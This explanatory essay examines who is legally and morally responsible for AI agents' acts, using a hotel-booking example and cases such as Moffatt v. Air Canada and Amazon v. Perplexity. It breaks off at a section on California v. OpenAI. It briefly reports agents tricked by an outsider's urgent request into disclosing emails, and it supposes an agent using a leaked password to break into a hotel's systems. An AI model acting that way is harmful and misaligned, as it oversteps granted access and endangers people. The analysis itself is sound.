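# Who Is Responsible for What an AI System Does on Someone's Behalf, and Who Controls It When Its Developer Keeps Access

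## What does it mean for an AI system to act for someone, and for its developer to keep access?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, rather than only answering questions. People and companies use AI agents for work they would otherwise do themselves or give to an employee. The developer often keeps some access to the agent after a customer starts using it, and may be able to change its software, see what it has been doing, or switch it off. This raises the related questions of who is legally and morally responsible for what the agent does, and who controls it when several parties each control a part.

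A person hands over more to an AI agent than to ordinary software. A spreadsheet user specifies each operation. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe a traveller who asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for a new dentist appointment if the old one clashes. The traveller sets the goals, and the system decides which sites to search, which fare to take and what to write to the dentist. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this freedom to choose the means "solution autonomy" and contrast it with the "goal autonomy" that stays with the person. Much of the difficulty starts with solution autonomy, because the system may choose means that nobody wanted or expected.

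So far, saying that an AI agent acts "for" someone only describes who set its goal. Attribution goes further by treating the system's act as the act of a particular person or company. In law, the word "agent" also has an older meaning, which is a person or company that the law allows to act for another, called the principal. Whether any of the rules for legal agents apply to software is disputed.

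### A travel agency and 40 hotel rooms

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to book hotel rooms for its customers. The agent depends on a model, the trained part of the system that interprets requests and works out what to do next. The model's developer also hosts it, meaning that the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can update the model, read its logs (the records of its inputs and outputs) and suspend it. A clerk at the agency asks the agent to book 4 rooms, but it books 40 non-refundable rooms at $300 each. The agency faces a bill of $12,000 instead of the $1,200 it expected.

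Nobody yet knows why. The clerk may have worded the request badly, the agency may have set up the agent carelessly, or the developer may have changed the model the night before. The model may also have misread a clear request for reasons no one will ever reconstruct.

### The parties

The developer is the firm or person that built and trained the AI system. The host, often a cloud company, runs the computers on which the system operates. The deployer puts the system to work in its own name, as the travel agency does. The user gives the system its task, as the clerk does in the example. The injured third party is harmed despite having no part in building, hosting, deploying or using the system, such as a hotel whose bill the agency refuses to pay, or a traveller whom the hotel turned away because 36 empty rooms were counted as full.

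Legal texts divide the ground differently, which can confuse anyone who moves between them. The EU's AI Act, in the wording that the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, speaks of a "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Its "deployer" is whoever uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues call that second party the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in the middle that adapt a model to a narrower job. Article 3 has no separate word for the host. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology, does count hosting suppliers and affected third parties among the participants in its Legal Statement of July 2026, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. (Whittaker, a lawyer, sat on the expert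 group that supported the drafting.)

One firm can fill several of these roles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) observes that some developers carry out the whole process in-house, from collecting data to deployment, while others share it along a supply chain. Under the AI Act, a "downstream provider" can build a system around its own model or another firm's. In the example, the developer is also the host. If it sold hotel bookings to the public under its own brand, it would be the deployer as well.

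The roles can also move the other way. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An agency that obtained a copy and ran it on its own machines would be both host and deployer, and the developer would lose much of its control over the system. Asking which roles a firm fills is therefore usually more informative than asking what kind of firm it is.

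### Responsibility, liability and accountability

People use "responsible" in several senses and often switch between them when arguing about AI systems. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a list of these senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The most general is causation. Under the paper's suggested test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The clerk's request, the agency's decision to use an AI agent, and the developer's training of the model all pass this test, so causation alone does little to settle who is responsible.

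Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To be blameworthy, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. They think an AI system cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

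*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between being answerable, where others may fairly ask for one's reasons, and being blameworthy. Suppose the agency's manager had put no upper limit on the size of a booking. The manager owes an answer. "We book for tour groups every week" might justify the choice by showing that nothing was wrong with it. "The developer's manual told us a limit was already in place" would be an excuse, because the manager would be conceding that the agency should have had a limit but denying that he or she deserves blame for the lack of one. The manager may still be to blame only if neither a justification nor an excuse succeeds.

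Legal liability exposes a person or company to a sanction, which in cases like this one is normally an order to pay compensation. Fault-based liability requires proof that someone was careless or intended the harm, while strict liability does not. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone acting for you, even if you were not at fault. The usual case is an employer who pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness.

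Fault is the normal basis for liability in England. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's finding that liability without fault arises only in limited cases involving defective products. The Taskforce also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this is because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. The travel agency could still be vicariously liable for a careless clerk. The Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, though they are likely to consider it.

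Liability can be entirely separate from moral responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives strict and vicarious liability as the standard cases in which a person is liable regardless of moral responsibility. An engineer at the developer might also deserve blame for releasing an update without testing it, even though the contract with the agency limits what the developer has to pay.

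Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to put it right, though usage varies considerably. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) follows Bovens's (2007) definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can ask questions and pass judgment. That paper treats liability as part of accountability, whereas Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean being open to blame.

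It helps in practice to keep the duty to explain separate from liability and blame. The developer in the example holds the logs, so it is probably the only party that can show what the model received and produced. That seems a good enough reason to ask it to explain, even if it owes the agency no money and its staff did nothing wrong.

### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean the right to direct a system, the practical ability to change or stop it, or the knowledge needed to use that ability. With a simple tool, one person usually has all three, so a single word is enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Indian law, suggests that a deployer who can configure, constrain and terminate an AI agent probably has control in the legal sense. A court may well agree, but a deployer could have all of those powers and still not know that it was time to use them.

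A driver who switches a car to self-driving mode can have the right to control it without the ability to do so. The driver is entitled to take the wheel and must agree beforehand to do so immediately when required, but Porter and colleagues point out that drivers often have too little time to take over effectively. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, observes more generally that a "right to control" is a convention that depends on others complying with it. He also argues that responsibility tends to lie downstream, with whoever accepts a system's output, up to and including the end user. That conclusion is much more contestable, and it does not follow from his point about rights.

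In the reverse case, someone can direct an AI agent without having the right to, and this has happened in tests. Cheong and colleagues recount findings by Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented AI agents that disclosed 124 emails, including bank account details and medical records, after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. Cheong and colleagues say this happens because an AI agent cannot reliably verify who its legitimate user is and processes all text in the same way, whatever its source.

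A person may have the right and the ability to intervene in what an AI system does, but not know that there is a reason to. In some commercial tools for software developers, one instruction from a user causes the AI agent to start a team of other agents, which act without asking the user to confirm each step. The user is entitled to intervene and may have a stop button, but may see nothing that would prompt them to use it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the developer's design prevents the user from observing these sub-agents, courts should not treat the user's failure to step in as breaking the chain of causation between that design and the harm. This reasoning is hard to resist, because a person cannot sensibly be at fault for failing to stop something that someone else kept them from seeing.

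In the travel agency example, all three senses are split between the agency and the developer. The agency has the right to tell the AI agent what to book. The developer has the ability to change or suspend the model, and whether it also has the right depends mostly on the contract. As for knowledge, the clerk can tell from the bill that something has gone wrong but can't see inside the model. The developer has logs that may record a request for 4 rooms next to a booking for 40, but it may not have read them in time.

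Reed and colleagues describe the same pattern across whole supply chains. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but may not know the limitations, so no single party knows both. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor (2025) for the principle that coherent accountability requires one party to have knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. If that is right, no single party in the example clearly qualifies.

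Two papers give reasons not to place all the responsibility on the deployer, the agency whose name is on the booking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that different participants hold rights in different layers of one system, and that recording a firm as owner of the deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, which can weaken it when the people responsible lack practical control. Neither point excuses the agency from paying. Reed and colleagues, who share the concern, would still hold the regulated firm that uses the system primarily responsible, and would add duties for the others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

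### Retained access, backdoors and ways to stop a system

Retained access is any power a developer still has over a system after others have begun to use it. In the example, these are the powers to update the model, read its logs and suspend it, but real developers may have others. A backdoor is retained access concealed from those who use or run the system.

Published definitions of "backdoor" agree more on concealment than on motive. The entry *backdoor* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. A US government definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* describes a backdoor as "typically unauthorized" and "hidden". *Backdoor*, an entry by the digital rights group EFF, says the access is generally not visible to the user but can have legitimate uses, such as opening troubleshooting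 tools. A developer with good intentions can therefore still build a backdoor.

An openly declared update channel and a concealed one might run on identical code, but the other parties can only respond to a channel they know about. A travel agency that knows the developer can change the model overnight can refuse the arrangement, bargain over it, or insist on notice and run a few test bookings after each change. When 40 rooms appear on the bill, it also knows to ask whether an update went out the day before. If the channel is concealed, the agency can do none of this, and it will probably trace the problem to the clerk, the only visible possible cause. The agency also can't guard the channel against anyone else. TechTarget's *backdoor (computing)* notes that attackers use backdoors that software developers installed.

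However, a developer can be only partly open about the channel. It might declare the channel without saying what each update changes, or disclose it to the agency in a clause that nobody there reads. Declaring the channel also doesn't make it secure, because an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can still send a harmful update through it.

An emergency stop, often called a "kill switch" in the press, is a way to halt a system quickly from outside. The developer's power to suspend the model would serve as one. The AI Act's definition of "recall" similarly covers disabling the use of a system that deployers already have. A fail-safe, by contrast, is a design that brings a system to a harmless state by itself when something goes wrong. For instance, the agency might give its AI agent a spending permission that lapses every hour unless a member of staff renews it. If the staff lose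 contact with the agent, the permission lapses and its purchases stop.

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the problem and acts. A fail-safe works without anyone's attention at the time, but it covers only the kinds of failure its designers foresaw. For example, a spending permission that must be renewed every hour would not have stopped a single bad order placed ten minutes after renewal. Both can prevent the next mistake, but neither can reverse a non-refundable booking the system has already made.

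## Is a person bound by what an AI system says or agrees for them?

Whether the travel agency has to pay for its 40 rooms depends first on attribution, or whose act the booking was. An AI system can make a false statement, for instance that a hotel has a lift, and somebody may lose money by believing it. A firm that is responsible for the statement usually has to pay for the resulting loss, and often only if it was careless. An AI system can also send the message that completes a contract. A party to a contract has to perform it or pay for failing to, even if it was careful.

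Courts and legislatures have mostly treated software as a tool and its output as the act of whoever uses it. It is harder to decide who counts as the user and when the other party is not entitled to rely on that output.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on what an AI system says concerns a dispute over a few hundred dollars between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada. In November 2022, soon after his grandmother died, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to another page of the site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused to pay. One of its representatives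 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Rivers (2024) decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

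Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless statement and reasonable reliance on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded CA$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to CA$812.02.

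*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims tribunal's decision, made on written submissions, and it does not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to a lawyers' discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

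The claim rested on negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline.

### Contracts that nobody reads before they are made

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted, covers contracts made by software. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person's review. An AI agent that books hotel rooms easily fits this definition. The official commentary describes such a program as a tool and holds the person who employs it responsible for the results. The word "agent" in the definition does not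 make the program a legal agent.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. The travel agency therefore cannot get out of the booking just because nobody there saw it before it was sent. Ordinary law still determines the terms of the contract.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule with a condition attached. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract is to bind. The Act does not define those two words. It removes one objection, that a machine took part, and leaves the question of whose act it was to other law. For a vending machine the answer is obvious. It is much less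 so if an outsider takes over the travel agency's AI agent with a malicious email and makes it book rooms. The agency could then argue that the booking was the outsider's act, even though it came from the agency's account. (An outsider whom nobody can identify raises further problems, which a later section takes up.)

Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. In the hotel example, this points to the agency, which uses the AI agent to book rooms, rather than the developer, which supplies a model and has no interest in the rooms.

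Under the Model Law, a surprising action can still be attributable to the agency. But the hotel may not rely on the action if the agency could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the agency did not expect it. This is sensible, because an agency that could disown every surprising booking would have little reason to supervise its system, and a hotel that can see an obvious error has no good claim to profit from it. However, a model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the older American statutes contain no equivalent rule.

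### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

A rule about what the other side knew is hard to apply if the other side is also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

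In April 2017, Quoine cut its own quoting program off from outside market data through an oversight, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money by automatically buying ether for them. The main offers left were B2C2's, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

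Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was mistaken about a contract's terms if the other party knew of the mistake. Because programs had made the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked to the programmer of B2C2's software, because the software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what he had written it to do. They asked whether, at any time up to the moment of the contract, he had known or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in a thin market and had not planned to exploit a mistake. They also held that the mistake was about how the exchange would work, rather than about a term of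 the contracts.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error. His test has the advantage that a firm cannot escape the duty to notice absurd prices by automating its trading. The majority's test makes trades more certain, because neither side has to worry about what a hypothetical observer would have thought of them.

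The majority's approach also fits AI agents badly. Someone who writes a fixed pricing rule can explain its purpose. But the developer of a language model did not write a rule for any particular hotel booking, and the deployer may have written only a short instruction such as "get good rates", so examining what either of them was thinking will often reveal nothing relevant. For such systems, Lord Mance's question seems easier to answer and fairer to the mistaken party, but the court in *Quoine* did not have to decide the point.

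### Can software have authority?

The law has well-developed rules about when a human intermediary can bind the person they act for. Suppose the travel agency's clerk telephones the hotel instead of using the AI agent. The clerk is then the agency's legal agent, and has actual authority to do whatever the clerk reasonably understands the agency to want from what it has said and done. If the manager asked for 4 rooms, the clerk has actual authority to book 4.

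An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. If the agency has let the clerk make bookings by telephone for years, the hotel can reasonably believe that the clerk may book 40 rooms. The agency then owes the hotel for all 40, even though the clerk broke instructions, and may have a claim against the clerk. The clerk would not have apparent authority to book 40 rooms if the hotel knew that any booking above 10 needed a manager's signature.

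Parts of agency law do not fit software. Agency begins with the consent of both sides, and the American Law Institute's Restatement of the subject describes it as a relationship between persons. An AI agent cannot consent in the required sense, and it has no legally recognised understanding of what its principal wants. Actual authority therefore has no basis, although a court could use the travel agency's instructions and settings as a substitute. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on one party's conduct and another's reasonable belief. A hotel that has received and been paid for 200 bookings through the travel agency's AI agent has good grounds to treat the next one as genuine, regardless of what happens inside the model.

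*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, argues against applying agency law wholesale to software. The trainer sets an AI model's weights, the host adds system instructions, another firm may add its own prompts, and the user makes a request. All four affect what the system does, and the developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security reasons. A human legal agent must be loyal to one principal unless everyone consents to an exception. An AI agent cannot meet this duty, and the paper warns that an AI agent completely loyal to its user would also carry out illegal orders.

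The paper adds that agency law works on people because they fear losing money, reputation or freedom, and a model has none of these to lose. It also rejects treating the AI agent as a "subagent", a helper whom a legal agent appoints, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. In its example, an imaginary literary agency uses AI agents to pitch authors' books. The paper concludes that only the literary agency itself could plausibly be the legal agent, and that it should take full responsibility for what its systems do.

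Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, do not want to apply agency law directly to software either, but they think engineers can use it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". Centuries of disputes about human intermediaries have shown where delegation goes wrong, for example when a legal agent exceeds their authority or an outsider cannot tell what that authority is. Engineers can address each problem by technical means.

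Much of Desai and Riedl's confidence rests on APIs, the interfaces that determine which requests one program will accept from another. A hotel's API could reject any order above 10 rooms unless a second message confirmed it. They also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. Developers should also, in their view, make AI agents explain themselves in ways that let users prevent mistakes as well as correct them. A clerk who saw "40 rooms, non-refundable, $12,000" before payment would probably have stopped the booking.

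The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Most of the objections in *Agents Aren't Agents* concern what a legal agent owes its principal, such as loyalty and care. The hotel's claim against the travel agency does not depend on those duties, since even a disloyal human employee can bind an employer. If a court treated the developer as the agency's legal agent, the hotel could still claim from the agency, and the main difference would be that the agency could claim more easily from the developer. Desai and Riedl's proposals would prevent many disputes, but courts would still need a rule for the rest.

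### Is the user's permission enough if the other side objects?

The hotel in the example is willing to deal with the agency's software, but Amazon has refused to deal with some AI agents. Its dispute with the AI company Perplexity tests how far a user's permission goes. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in the way that would have let Amazon block it.

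Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

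On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. The customer was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the screenshots they received and the instructions they sent back did not by themselves amount to entry. The court was also reluctant to read the Act in a way that might make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

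The court decided that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether the user's permission outweighed the website's refusal. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and whether different facts might show enough control over the Assistant for Perplexity itself to have accessed Amazon. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. This could be awkward for customers, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon, they also agreed to its terms and may be breaking them.

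Amazon has since relied more on those conditions. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon had requested a rehearing, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

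Amazon's case against Perplexity continues, and no court has yet given a final judgment. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

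For now, a user's permission probably makes an AI agent's acts count as the user's own, but it does not oblige anyone else to deal with the agent. A hotel could refuse all bookings made by software, even if a travel agency had authorized its system to make them.

### Does the agency owe $12,000?

Suppose the hotel accepts bookings by software and the law resembles that of most US states. The agency used the AI agent to book rooms, the agent ordered 40, and the hotel's system confirmed the order. Nothing suggests that an outsider was behind the order, and under section 14 it does not matter that nobody at the agency read it. The starting point is therefore that the agency has a contract for 40 rooms and owes $12,000.

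A private instruction to its AI agent never to book more than 10 rooms would not have helped the agency, because the hotel could not have known about it. But if the agency's account with the hotel had stated that larger orders needed a telephone call, the hotel would have had notice, and the agency would have a good argument that the order did not bind it.

The agency's other main defence is mistake. The agency wanted 4 rooms but the order was for 40, so its mistake was about a term of the contract, unlike the mistake in *Quoine*. American courts can release a party from a contract based on a serious mistake about a basic assumption if that party did not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The hotel would reply that the agency accepted this risk by letting software spend its money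 without a limit.

Much then depends on what the hotel could see. Travel agencies often book 40 rooms for tour groups, and $300 is an ordinary price, so nothing in the order alone suggests a mistake. The agency's case would be much stronger if the order listed four guests, or if a receptionist had noticed that the agency had never taken more than 6 rooms but still confirmed the order without asking about it. If no hotel employee saw the order, the *Quoine* majority would consider the state of mind of whoever programmed the hotel's booking system, who almost certainly had no thought of profiting from such errors. Lord Mance would ask what a reasonable hotelier would have made of an order of 40 rooms for four named guests. On those facts, the agency could lose under the majority's test but win under Lord Mance's.

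Even if the clerk calls five minutes after the confirmation, the hotel learns of the mistake only after the contract exists, and it may insist on the non-refundable rate. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some errors by giving prompt notice, but only errors made in dealing with the other side's electronic agent, and only if that agent gave no chance to correct them. This rule doesn't cover the clerk, who was dealing with the agency's own electronic agent.

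A successful defence would normally undo the whole contract rather than cut the order to 4 rooms, so the agency would have to book the 4 rooms again at whatever price the hotel then charged. The agency could also lose the defence if it discovered the mistake and then started selling the 36 spare rooms to other customers, because a court would probably conclude that it had accepted the booking.

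## Who answers when an AI system harms a third party?

The hotel can sue the travel agency on their contract, but the booking may also hurt people who have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose the traveller the hotel turned away paid $150 more to stay elsewhere. She would have to sue in tort, and she would probably lose, because English and American courts rarely make a stranger pay for a purely financial loss. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 against businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

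A claimant who is physically injured has more legal options. Suppose the agency's AI agent, while looking for a lower price, finds a leaked password, enters a second hotel's computer system and corrupts the software that runs its door locks. A guest who can't get out of her room breaks her wrist forcing the door. She could sue for negligence or try to hold somebody vicariously liable. A public authority might call the system a public nuisance, and a prosecutor might consider criminal charges.

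### Negligence

The guest would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. She would not have to show that anyone meant to hurt her.

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that general kind of harm. The exact sequence of events matters much less, so a claim could succeed even though nobody at the agency or the developer imagined a jammed door. If the developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes used passwords it came across, a break-in somewhere was foreseeable, even if the particular hotel was not. A broken wrist is harder to foresee, and the developer would have a respectable argument there. The agency would have a better one if it had bought an ordinary booking tool and nobody had warned it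 of this behaviour.

This gives developers an incentive not to test their models thoroughly or publish the dangers they find, because the results are evidence that they foresaw those dangers. A developer that never tested could still be liable for what it ought to have known, but the guest would have to prove that with experts instead of the firm's own reports.

It is also unclear what reasonable care requires, because courts have decided few cases about AI agents. A defendant can help its case by pointing out that its competitors take the same precautions, but that isn't conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, which would have brought warning of a storm, even though much of the industry did without them.

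The guest also has to trace her injury through several firms. The developer trained the model, the agency ran it with access to the internet, and the second hotel may have leaked its own password. More than one careless party can be a legal cause of the same injury, and a later party's conduct usually excuses an earlier party only if that conduct was out of the ordinary. The developer will blame the agency for ignoring the manual, and the agency will reply that the manual didn't cover passwords. The guest has seen neither the manual nor the logs, so she will probably sue both the developer and the agency.

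How a court divides the fault can greatly affect how much she collects. In California she could collect all her medical bills and lost wages from either firm, but each pays for her pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault. If the court puts 70% of the fault on the agency and the agency is bankrupt, she loses 70% of her compensation for pain and suffering.

### The excuse that California has abolished

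Either firm might also argue that the AI agent used the password on its own initiative, so the firm didn't cause the harm. This argument often works when a human makes the choice. A shop that sells a crowbar, for example, isn't normally liable for a burglary the buyer later decides to commit.

Defendants in California can no longer make this argument about AI systems. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule therefore applies to both the developer and the agency.

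The statute leaves every other defence open and expressly preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can also present evidence of the fault of "any other person or entity". The developer could argue that no careful firm would have expected the model to use a stray password, or that the agency had switched off a filter that would have prevented it. The developer presumably could not ask a jury to assign 30% of the fault to the model, which is neither a person nor an entity in the usual legal sense.

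The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it does seem narrow. AB 316 gives the guest no new claim, and she still has to prove carelessness. A judge can stop a lawyer from saying that the model acted by itself, but the lawyer can still use the same facts to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The lawyer now has to connect those facts to what a careful firm would have known and done.

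### Vicarious liability and the vendor as legal agent

To establish vicarious liability, the guest would need to identify a wrongdoer, show that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a similar position, and connect the wrong to the job. She cannot meet the first requirement with an AI agent, because the wrongdoer has to be a legal person and an AI agent is not one.

The agency would probably have to compensate the guest for a clerk's carelessness, even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. But if it replaces the clerk with software, the guest has to prove that the agency or another firm was careless. A legislature could close this gap by making deployers strictly liable for their AI agents, though a small travel agency may be the party that understands the model least.

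A lawsuit over hiring software instead treats the company that supplies the software as the legal agent. Workday sells tools that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued it in 2023, saying its software had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII*, she relied on earlier decisions under which an employer's agent can itself be liable if the employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform. Workday said it merely supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. The law firm Seyfarth reports that Lin rejected this description at that stage because Mobley had plausibly alleged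 that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others. According to the Workforce Bulletin, she also thought that an "artificial distinction" between human and software decision-makers could gut the anti-discrimination laws.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). Disparate impact means that a practice, whatever its purpose, harms a protected group more than others. This theory suits claims about AI systems because applicants can rely on statistics and don't need to show that anyone had a discriminatory motive.

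In a further order on 22 June 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment discrimination statute depends on its customers' liability. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that under a 2023 decision of the state's Supreme Court, Workday is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. The applicants therefore don't have to prove a case against each employer before they can hold Workday liable.

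Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up a provisional group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that she will hold a hearing on the class in March. Workday says the claimants have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. It also says most of those customers never used one of the three disputed features. If employers used the tools in very different ways, the applicants may have to fight many separate cases.

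The guest with the broken wrist would gain little from *Mobley*. Federal employment law defines an "employer" to include an employer's agents, which gave Judge Lin a statutory basis that ordinary negligence claims lack. The developer of a general-purpose model also seems less directly involved in the decision than a company that sells software specifically for screening applicants. The guest can also sue the developer for its own carelessness, whether or not the developer is anyone's legal agent.

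### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The suit is the largest test so far of who answers for harm by AI agents.

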